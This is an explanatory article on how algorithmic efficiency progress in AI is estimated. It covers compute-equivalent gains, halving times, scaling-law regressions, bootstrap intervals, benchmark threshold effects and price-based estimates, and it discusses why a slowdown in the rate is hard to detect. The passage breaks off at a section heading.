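# Detecting a slowdown in noisy estimates of algorithmic efficiency progress in AI

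## What algorithmic efficiency progress is and what would count as a slowdown

Developers train an AI model by running many arithmetic operations over a body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) a little at each step. The number of those operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. More training compute generally gives a more capable model, but a better network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data can also bring a model to the same level with fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Some authors prefer the term "software progress" because the measured gains come from better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, counts data quality and training techniques along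 with algorithms on its topic page *AI software progress*.

Most published estimates describe this fall with a single constant rate. It is fairly easy to show that the rate has been well above zero, but much harder to tell whether it has stayed the same.

### The first measurement

Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by how the number of steps it takes grows with the length of the list. This doesn't work for neural networks, which give approximate answers to tasks with no clear measure of difficulty. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) instead held performance constant and measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. Top-5 accuracy is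 the share of pictures for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, mostly re-ran existing designs from open-source code. For each design they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the images needed to reach the target accuracy. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, which is 44 times less compute in total. They report this as one halving every 16 months (44× is about 5.5 halvings, which over exactly seven years would be one every 15 months or slightly more). Moore's Law, the historical doubling of hardware efficiency about every two years, would have cut the cost 11× over the same period.

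The 44× estimate depends on six designs that held the record in turn, and on choices about how to train them. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. A smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of 2 to 4, with little effect on final accuracy.

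This kind of measurement captures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a frontier model has already reached. It leaves out what AlexNet contributed by reaching that capability first, and Hernandez and Brown thought such first advances were probably the larger part of progress. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the work, explicitly declines to speculate on how far the trend would extend.

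### Loss, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

For language models, the bar is usually a loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely tokens.

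Suppose an old training method, the reference algorithm, needs 100 units of compute to reach a perplexity of 20, and a new method needs 25. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is 4×, because the old one needs four times as much compute to match it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f(100) = 4. The gain is written as a function of compute because f(1,000) may not also be 4. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute.

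Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. A developer who trains with the new method on 100 units of compute has 400 units of effective compute, if the gain is still 4× at that higher level of performance. If a later innovation halves the compute requirement again, the accumulated gain is 8× and the same 100 units count as 800. OpenAI's summary compares this with adjusting money for inflation, because a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

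The word "gain" is ambiguous when the gain isn't a constant 4×. Suppose the old method would need 1,000 units, rather than 400, to match what the new method does with 100. The gain is then 4× if measured by the units needed to reach the old method's performance, and 10× if measured by the units needed to reach the new method's performance. Anson Ho warns in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that people often conflate these two measures, and that they may differ more as the years between the methods increase.

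### Rates and halving times

The halving time T is the number of months it takes for the compute requirement to fall by half. The rate of progress from algorithms alone is r = 12/T doublings of effective compute per year, so the requirement falls by a factor of 2^r each year.

| Halving time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | What a 100-unit requirement becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
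| 3.6 months | 3.32 | 10× | 10 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.83× | 35 |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.68× | 59 |
| 32 months | 0.375 | 1.30× | 77 |
| 60 months | 0.2 | 1.15× | 87 |
| Never | 0 | 1× | 100 |

The 16-month row is the AlexNet result. The 8-month row is close to the central estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an estimate that other authors often round to 3× a year. The 60-month row is the only one that anyone in this early literature proposed as a sign of a slowdown. Hernandez and Brown wrote that gains of about 2× every five years would be a clear indicator that progress had slowed. That is a fall of almost three quarters from their own rate, so the test would miss a fall of a quarter or a half, which would still matter a good deal to a forecaster.

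Researchers often report halving times, but a test for a slowdown should use the rate, in doublings per year. The two measures are equally informative when the trend is healthy, but the halving time changes abruptly when the rate is near zero. A fall from 1.5 doublings a year to 0.75 lengthens the halving time from 8 months to 16, and a further fall of 0.75 makes it infinite. If the rate is slightly negative, the halving time becomes a large negative number, even though rates just above and just below zero mean nearly the same progress.

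Converting a rate to a halving time also distorts its error range. An estimate of 0.75 ± 0.5 doublings a year has a symmetric range, but the equivalent halving time is 16 months, with a range of 9.6 to 48 months.

Ho and colleagues had the worst version of this problem when they re-estimated the trend without the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that now dominates language modeling. The central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Taken literally, that interval includes a halving time of zero, which is infinitely fast progress, and excludes infinity, which is no progress at all. They sensibly concluded that the remaining data were too noisy to show a trend. An interval for the rate of progress would have made this clear, because no progress is a rate of zero, which is in the middle of the rate scale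 but at both ends of the halving-time scale.

### What "slowing" can mean

People who write that algorithmic progress is slowing may mean any of four things. Suppose a task needs 100 units of compute today and that amount has been halving every 16 months.

At a lower rate of progress, the requirement keeps falling, but more slowly. On the old trend, the task needs about 35 units after two years and 12.5 after four. If the rate halves after the second year, the task needs 21 units after four years.

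In a complete halt, the rate is zero and the task still needs 35 units in year four. A forecast's implications can depend on whether progress slows or halts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small compute budgets catch up with the frontier. A substantially lower rate weakens this catch-up, but the long-run result holds as long as progress shared across the field does not stop altogether.

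A slowdown can mean a fall in research productivity, the gain per unit of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, assuming that both grow steadily. Effort combines researchers, computing power for experiments and AI systems that do research. If efficiency and effort each double 1.5 times a year, the return is 1. If effort starts to double three times a year while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the return halves but the rate of progress does not change. This is roughly what happened with computer chips. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early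 1970s. Conversely, if laboratories stopped expanding their research, the rate of progress would fall even at a constant return.

Algorithms' share of total improvement can fall simply because spending on compute grew faster. Ho and colleagues found that the share fell in language models without a clear fall in the rate of algorithmic progress.

From here on, "slowdown" means only the lower rate or the complete halt. The productivity claim and the share claim may each help explain or predict a slowdown, but evidence for either is not evidence that the rate has dropped.

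The worked example also shows how small the signal is. Two years after the rate halves, the slowed trend is at 21 units and the old trend would be at 12.5, a difference of a factor of 1.68. A change to the learning-rate schedule alone moved Hernandez and Brown's measurements by a factor of 2 to 4.

### Why the rate matters and why it is in doubt

Small differences in the rate of algorithmic progress compound. At 1.5 doublings a year, five years of progress multiply effective compute by about 180, even with no new hardware. At half that rate, the factor is about 13. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many forecasts of AI capabilities, such as the *AI 2027* scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency. If the compute needed for a capability falls fast, one that only the largest laboratories can afford today comes within reach of much smaller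 groups a few years later.

Cunningham and colleagues also need the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to work out when AI systems that help with AI research could keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. This would require the product of three quantities to exceed 1. One of the three is the return to research, and its numerator is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list that growth rate inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns that company data could settle.

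Published estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. In a February 2026 newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected estimates for the early, compute-heavy stage of language-model training, and their error bars ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess for all of training was 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. These intervals describe an average rate over several years. A slowdown is a difference between two rates, each estimated from less data, so its uncertainty is usually larger. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of nine months for image classification, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes a rate half as fast (18 months). They assumed a constant rate because they had too few models per year, and they warned readers not to treat it as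 a finding. A test on data like these has little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a change of a given size if the change is real.

The rate also depends on what one measures and at what scale. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for machine translation fell 61-fold over three years, halving every six months, compared with every 16 months for images. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the choice of reference algorithm can matter even more. In one projected sequence of ever larger language models, the gain over the LSTM, the network design that transformers displaced, grew by 63% a year, while the gain over a standard transformer stayed at 2×. The gains in such a sequence come from applying old ideas at greater scale, so they would shrink if compute growth stalled, even if researchers kept finding new ideas as fast as ever.

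A few innovations may account for most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They extrapolated this figure from small experiments, and larger ones could change the exact share. If it is roughly right, long gaps between big steps are normal, so several slow years could be an ordinary gap or the start of a real decline.

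## How a rate and its error interval are estimated from past models

Hernandez and Brown measured progress by re-running old designs. Most later estimates use results that others had already published. Researchers record the publication date, size and performance of many models, then fit an equation that includes the date as an input. If newer models perform better than older ones of the same size, the coefficient on the date reflects the difference, and the researchers read that coefficient as algorithmic progress.

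### The method's origin in computer vision

Erdil and Besiroglu developed this approach for ImageNet because they thought that re-running old designs could understate progress. Some newer designs are only better at a larger scale than AlexNet's, and an old design re-run today benefits from faster software than its inventors had. They instead used data on about a hundred models as published, with at most three from any one paper. Epoch AI describes this data as observational rather than experimental in its summary of the paper. Most of the papers did not report total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design and the number of training passes, or from the hardware and the training time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

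Their equation predicts a model's accuracy from a compute term and a data term. The compute term is

C = α₁ + α_Year × (Year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

The fitted formula adds a term for the date to a term for log compute, so a year of progress can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. The estimated coefficients were 0.159 per year and 0.154 per unit of log compute, so a year of progress had slightly more effect than multiplying compute by e (2.7). The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore halved every ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 years, or about 8 months. The paper's headline figure of nine months is the mean from repeating the fit on resampled data (8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40). This is equivalent to 1.3 doublings of efficiency per year, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.4.

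The fit was fragile because the equation often had several solutions that were far apart but matched the data about equally well. In 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, the fit produced a different one. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to add prior assumptions to keep the data coefficients realistic. With more models per year, they could have estimated a separate level of efficiency for each year instead of a constant rate, which would have made a slowdown visible.

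### From a scaling law to a halving time

Ho and colleagues, a group that includes Erdil and Besiroglu, carried the method over to language models. They started from a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as a model grows, which Jordan Hoffmann and others had published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the error due to limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink, and in practice they are small. At the fitted data exponent of 0.030, doubling the training data shrinks the last term by only about 2%.

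Algorithmic progress enters through "effective" quantities. A model from year Y with N parameters performs as if it had N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters by the standards of a reference year Y₀, and effective data grows in the same way at a rate β′. Putting these into the scaling law multiplies the middle term by exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) and the last term by exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀)). The fit estimates α_year and β_year, along with the two exponents, which the paper calls α_param and β_data. The rest is arithmetic:

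1. Effective parameters grow at a rate of α_year/α_param per year, and effective data at β_year/β_data. Dividing ln 2 by each rate gives a doubling time in years.
2. Training compute is approximately 6ND (about six operations per parameter for every token), so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates.
3. The doubling times therefore combine as 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_C, T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective compute, parameters and data.

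The doubling time of effective compute is the same as the halving time of the compute requirement. With the published point estimates, effective parameters grow at −0.001/0.083, or about −0.01 a year, and effective data grows at 0.038/0.030, or about 1.27 a year. The sum is 1.25, which is 1.8 doublings a year and a halving time of 6.6 months. The paper's headline figure for this equation is slightly different, 6.1 months, because it is the median over many resampled datasets.

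As in the vision paper, α′ and β′ are constants, so the method estimates one average rate for 2012 to 2023. A slowdown in, say, 2021 would lower that average only slightly. Ho and colleagues compared rates before and after several cutoff years in a separate test, which they described as under-powered.

### The data and the choice of equation

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from around 200 papers, including 25 that they evaluated themselves. They used test perplexity on Penn Treebank, an older set of newspaper text, and on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which both come from Wikipedia and share a test set. They kept only models for which they could find the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size. They left out models that look up text while predicting it, compressed models, and a few other kinds that probably scale differently. About 231 models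 remained, of which 103 were transformers.

Ho and colleagues then had to choose an equation, because the scaling law allows many. Each benchmark could have its own constants, exponents or rate of progress. Progress could act through parameters, data or both, and the exponents could change over time. They tried 15 such structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero, for a total of 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the equation on every model but one, predicts the loss of the one left out, and repeats until each model has been left out once.

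The preferred equation gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It sets E to zero because E could not be determined from the data. Another structure predicted slightly better (a mean squared error of about 0.042, compared with 0.048), but it had a different rate of progress for each benchmark, and the goal was a single rate.

Equations with no date in them and the same exponents for every design had cross-validation errors of about 0.063. The versions in which progress acts only through data, only through parameters, or through both had errors between 0.046 and 0.047 at their best settings. The date therefore clearly helps to predict the loss, but the three versions predict it about equally well, so the data support the existence of progress much more strongly than any particular account of how it happened.

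A mean squared error of 0.047 means the equation typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22, or its perplexity by roughly 24%. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the typical error is larger than two years of progress. The trend estimate is usable only because it averages over a couple of hundred models.

### The published intervals

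The intervals come from bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new dataset at random from the old one, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, then fits the equation again and records the halving time. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the halving times form a 90% interval. Ho and colleagues mostly used 100 repetitions, so only about five halving times lie beyond each end of the interval, which makes the ends rather noisy.

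For the preferred equation, the median halving time is 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the refits from the different structures, to allow for the possibility that this equation is wrong, gives a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The main text labels the pooled interval as 95%, while the abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote comparing the results with an earlier version, which used 95% intervals, gives a wider interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months.

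The earlier version, the March 2024 preprint, gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the preferred equation. The table shows all of these estimates on the three scales, converted from the halving times.

| Estimate | Halving time in months | Interval type | Doublings per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2022 | 9.0 (3.6 to 25.4) | 95% | 1.3 (0.5 to 3.4) | 2.5× (1.4× to 10×) |
| Language, preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 95% | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.7) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
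| Language, published, preferred equation | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 95% | 2.0 (0.8 to 5.0) | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
| Language, published, preferred equation | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 90% | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.6) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Language, published, pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 90% | 1.6 (0.5 to 7.1) | 3.0× (1.4× to 130×) |

Ho and colleagues did not believe the fast ends of these ranges, and wrote that they included them for transparency. At 130× a year, two years of progress would bring a gain of about 17,000×, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000× in eleven years of data. This is only limited evidence against such a rate, since early researchers rarely trained models with enough compute for a gain that large to show up. But the rate is also hard to reconcile with anything else known about the period.

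Between the preprint and the published version, Ho and colleagues reviewed their data again and fixed the errors they found. With the same preferred equation, the central rate rose from 1.4 to 2.0 doublings a year, and the 95% interval became more than twice as wide on that scale. They correctly note that the change was well within the uncertainty they had already reported, but correcting errors in one dataset moved the estimate by as much as a real slowdown of more than a quarter would have. They also changed the pooling. The preprint pooled the ten best-scoring specifications, several of which could share a structure. The published version takes one specification from each structure, which better represents the disagreement between structures.

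They also re-ran the published analysis with various changes, one at a time:

| Change to the preferred equation or its data | Halving time in months (90% interval) | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.6) |
| Add a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.6) |
| Estimate E instead of setting it to zero | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) | 2.2 (1.1 to 5.0) |
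| Keep only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 (1.7 to 12.6) | 2.1 (1.0 to 7.1) |
| Allow for correlation between models from one paper | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) | 2.7 (1.2 to 8.0) |

These estimates share most of their data and nearly all of their structure, so they could easily be wrong in the same way, though Ho and colleagues take the overlap between them as a sign of robustness. The slow end of the range stays close to one doubling a year, while the fast end varies from 3.6 to 8.0. The data therefore rule out slow average progress much better than very fast progress. This makes a slowdown harder to detect, because detecting one requires a firm upper limit on the old rate as well as a lower one. A rate of 1.5 doublings a year measured today could be a steep fall from the past rate or a modest rise, and both would be consistent with these intervals.

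### Why the intervals are so wide

Some of the error interval's width comes from missing data. Few models date from before 2017, and the early part of the trend depends on them. Developers tested their models on different benchmarks and often did not publish parameter counts, and about 40% of the models Ho and colleagues collected were unusable.

Some of the noise comes from inconsistent testing. Ho and colleagues list several differences in procedure that affect perplexity even when the algorithm stays the same. Undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 improved one model's perplexity by about 10%, as much as a typical year of algorithmic progress. Splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words improved an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, or more than three years' worth. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data lowered another model's perplexity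 from 8.27 to 5.59. They argue that such differences are too small to account for the whole trend, because testing procedures would have to become more favorable every year by about as much as the models improved. That seems right for the average rate, but a one-time switch to a more favorable procedure would look like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. They expect the switch to pieces of words to appear in their data as a one-time change of this kind, around the time of the first GPT models.

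Models from the same paper are another problem because they tend to share a codebase, a training procedure and any mistakes. One paper in the initial collection, on Meta's OPT models, supplied 14 models. Ho and colleagues kept at most three per paper in the main analysis. In the alternative analysis (the last row of the table above), they estimated the correlation between models from the same paper at about 0.45 and described it as not very strong. But by the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, 14 models with that correlation carry about as much information as two independent ones, and three carry about as much as 1.6.

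The hardest problem is that algorithms and compute improved together. Suppose that a 2021 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model and used 100 times as much compute. If loss falls steeply with scale, compute may explain the whole difference. If loss falls slowly with scale, better algorithms must explain much of it. An analyst could settle the matter with a very large model built by 2018 methods or a small one built by 2021 methods, but developers seldom publish either. (The choice of which models to publish can also bias the estimate, as well as widening its interval.)

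The range of scales in the data makes this worse. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The scaling laws by Hoffmann's group and by Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI have very different exponents, about 0.3 and 0.048, but their curves have similar slopes in this range, so the data can't easily distinguish between them.

The rate is a ratio with an exponent in the denominator, so uncertainty about the exponent makes the rate uncertain too. The published 90% interval for the data exponent is 0.020 to 0.050. If only the data exponent varies over this interval and everything else stays at its central value, the halving time ranges from about 4 to 11 months, which covers most of the published interval for the halving time. This is only a rough guide, since the coefficients are not independent of each other. The fast end of the interval is unstable because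 the rate becomes very large as an exponent in the denominator approaches zero.

### Two coefficients that the data cannot separate

The fit has two coefficients for time, one for parameters (α_year) and one for data (β_year). In the preprint, the estimate for α_year was 0.004, with a 95% interval of −0.058 to 0.032, and the estimate for β_year was 0.036, with an interval of −0.002 to 0.080. Neither was significantly different from zero, so neither estimate would show algorithmic progress on its own.

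This is because the two coefficients are negatively correlated. The loss is the sum of a parameter term and a data term. If one term improves a bit faster over time and the other a bit more slowly, the predicted loss is almost the same, so both cases fit the data about equally well. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 1,000 resampled datasets, the datasets that gave a high α_year gave a low β_year. The sum of the two was positive in 95.2% of cases, and the halving time for effective compute, which depends on both, was significant even though neither coefficient was. The published version shows much the same pattern, with a positive sum in 94.9% of cases.

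The data therefore constrain only the combined improvement, and only loosely. How that improvement is split between the two terms matters because their exponents differ. At the published exponents, an improvement of 0.038 a year gives 1.8 doublings of effective data a year if it is in the data term, but only 0.7 doublings of effective parameters a year if it is in the parameter term. Equations with progress in only one term predicted held-out models about equally well whichever term it was, so the data give little basis for choosing between them.

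### Negative halving times

When Ho and colleagues re-estimated the trend without transformers, they had only 127 models left, a little over half of the data. The published version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the halving time, which looks much narrower than the preprint's.

A halving time of −11.7 months implies that algorithms got worse, with the compute needed for a given loss doubling every 11.7 months, which is implausible. The negative value comes from fitting too many coefficients to too few models, which lets a few unusual models in a resampled dataset flip the sign of the estimate.

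The narrower interval does not show that the estimate is more precise. If its ends are percentiles of the refits, 5% of the refits had a halving time below −11.7 months, which is a rate between −1.0 and 0 doublings a year. Another 5% had a halving time above 8.0 months, which is a rate between 0 and 1.5. The other 90% had rates below −1.0 or above 1.5. The interval therefore leaves out the refits with moderate rates and contains all the extreme ones.

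Small choices about the full dataset can have a similar effect. The main analysis counts each training token once, however many times the model trained on it. When Ho and colleagues instead counted every pass, and assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't give the number, the median halving time in the published version fell to 1.7 months, with a 95% interval of −7.3 to 20.2. They are skeptical of this count because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the same text, and later passes help much less. The same calculation in the preprint had given a median of 9.1 months, with an interval of 4.8 to 16.9, which seemed to confirm the main result.

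## How the choice of benchmark and performance level changes the answer

A more direct method does not need a scaling law. The analyst picks a level of performance and looks up the training compute of each model that reached it. If the first model used 100 units, and models one and two years later used 40 and 15, a line fitted to the logarithms of these figures gives a rate of about 1.4 efficiency doublings a year. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study used an early version of this method.

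The difficulty is that the rate depends on the level the analyst picks.

### The same data at different levels

Ho and colleagues tried the direct method in an appendix to their preprint. They chose three well-known language models as reference levels, found other models with a similar loss, and fitted a line to each group's training compute over time.

| Reference model | Losses included | Halving time in months | Doublings per year |
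|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

The fastest rate is 2.5 times the slowest. The bands for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so a difference in difficulty can't explain much of the gap between their rates. The more likely cause is that each line depends on a handful of models, and a slightly different band includes different ones.

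The published version has only two reference levels. Megatron-LM's level now gives a halving time of 11.7 months, with the same band of losses, and ALiBi's gives 16.6 months. Ho and colleagues point out that both fall inside their pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. But both are longer than 11.3 months, the upper end of the interval for their preferred equation. Ho and colleagues do not rely on the direct method, because it depends on the reference level and because few later models have both a similar loss and a known training compute.

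### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu showed how much the level can matter for ImageNet by estimating the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right. AlexNet scored about 63%, and the best models trained without extra data had reached about 87% by 2021.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months | Doublings per year |
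|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 1.8 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 2.2 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 17.9 |

The estimated rates differ by more than a factor of ten, but nearly all of that spread comes from the last row. The rate rises by less than half between performance levels of 60% and 84%. At 88%, the estimate implies that the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 250,000 every year, which is not credible.

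According to Erdil and Besiroglu, easy thresholds make algorithmic improvements look less important, while hard ones make algorithms seem to explain almost all of the gain. Early models could reach an easy threshold with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms have little left to save and the measured rate is low. At a hard threshold, the old design may need far more compute or fail entirely. Suppose an old design levels off at 85% accuracy however much compute it gets. It might need twice as much compute as a new design to reach 70%, and fifty times as much to reach 84%. It could never reach 86%, so at that level the new design's gain is infinite.

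Language models show the same pattern at the easy end. Gundlach and colleagues, in their experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress, measured a total gain of about 7.9× over LSTMs at a loss of 5.3, where a model does about as well as guessing among 200 equally likely tokens. The average rate in the preprint by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000× over roughly a decade. (Some of that gap comes from the choice of reference algorithm.)

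A performance level that only the best model can reach this year will be easy to reach in five years. If the compute needed to reach a level falls fastest when the level is new, the trend line for any single level will flatten as the level ages, even if the field as a whole is improving at a constant rate. A flattening line at one old level is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. The evidence that compute requirements fall fastest at new levels is indirect, because it comes from comparing different levels rather than following one level for long enough.

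### Catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the direct method to recent models. Its author, Scher, took training compute from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and performance from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten widely used benchmarks. The main analysis includes only models whose compute estimates Epoch rates "confident" or "likely".

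The fitting rule works as follows:

1. Take a score on the index, such as 30, and go through the models in order of release.
2. Keep each model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time. Its slope is the rate for that score.
4. Repeat for scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five, and combine the slopes.

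The median slope corresponds to a 16× fall in compute each year, or 4.0 doublings. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, gives 57× (rounded to 60×), or 5.8 doublings. Both estimates are far above the 3× a year that people usually take from Ho and colleagues, but they also include gains made after pre-training (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text).

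The rate of progress varies widely between nearby scores. The compute requirement fell 8.6× a year at a score of 20, 210× at 25, 17× at 30 and about 30,000× at 45. The line at 45 is based on only six models released within seven months, yet it accounts for about 30% of the weighted total. Without it, the weighted average would fall from 57× to about 25×.

The first model in each series strongly affects the result. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated order of magnitude less compute. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tries the same method on a different combined index, mentions a similar pair: GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around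 5× less training compute. If compute kept falling 5× every month, it would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

One reader objected that two such models, Llama 3.1-405B (Meta's largest model of 2024) and Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, the steep fall afterwards reflects how inefficient those two models were, and removing them should bring the estimate back toward earlier ones. When Scher refitted the lines without them, the weighted average fell from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year (57× to 44×), and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the claim was wrong but still thought the drop was large for removing only two models.

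The reader also objected that a reliable method wouldn't give such a wide range of results or depend so much on choices that shouldn't matter. This objection is harder to answer. The median fell to 13× when Scher used only the "confident" compute estimates and rose to 70× when Scher used every model with an estimate. The fitting rule also picks out the model with the lowest compute, so a mistakenly low estimate is likely to set the trend. Errors like this led to rates such as 200× in early versions of the analysis. Missing data can bias the result too. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, but the data had no good estimate of its compute. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the slope at that level would be shallower.

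MIRI reports that Scher's overall expectation for the next year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. That is 4.3 doublings per year, with an interval of 1.0 to 7.6. The analysis is reasonable evidence that catch-up on benchmark scores was faster than 3× a year in this period, but the interval is too wide to help determine whether the rate rose or fell during that time.

### Rates inferred from falling prices

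*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices of language models rather than estimates of training compute. It multiplies the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of running the benchmark on that model. It then fits an equation in which the logarithm of that cost depends on the model's score and the date, and uses the coefficient on the date as the rate at which a given quality gets cheaper.

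Gundlach and colleagues fitted their main equation only to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Costs fell 5.3× a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7× a year on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, costs fell 4.6× and 4.7× a year. Hardware costs for a fixed performance drop by around 30% a year, so they divided the open-weight figures by about 1.43. This gave 3.2× and 3.3×, which they rounded to 3× a year.

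Estimating efficiency gains from prices requires several assumptions. Sellers' profit margins have to stay about the same. Gundlach and colleagues therefore prefer open-weight models, since many companies can sell access to the same model and competition should keep its price close to its cost. They saw a sudden price drop among closed models with middling GPQA scores but not among open ones, and suspect that competition caused it rather than technology. The 30% figure also has to match the hardware the sellers used. If a price war ended or chips became scarce, the estimated rate would fall even if algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

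The largest assumption is that the cost of running a model indicates the cost of training one. Comparing Gundlach and colleagues' 3× with the training estimates depends on this assumption, because they present the 3× as progress in running models. The two costs can move in opposite directions. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released about 7.5 months apart. The newer one scored higher and used about 11× less training compute, but it wrote out much longer reasoning before answering. Scher estimated that running the full index cost $38 with the newer model, about 11× the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

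The price estimates also depend on the performance level and on which models are included. Prices fell 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7× a year in the lowest. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models rather than just the best-value ones, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA was 0.85× a year, meaning efficiency got slightly worse. Even the preferred GPQA estimate of 3.2× a year has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. It is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year, but the two estimates cover different years and different stages of a model's life, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

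### How a benchmark can create a false change in the rate

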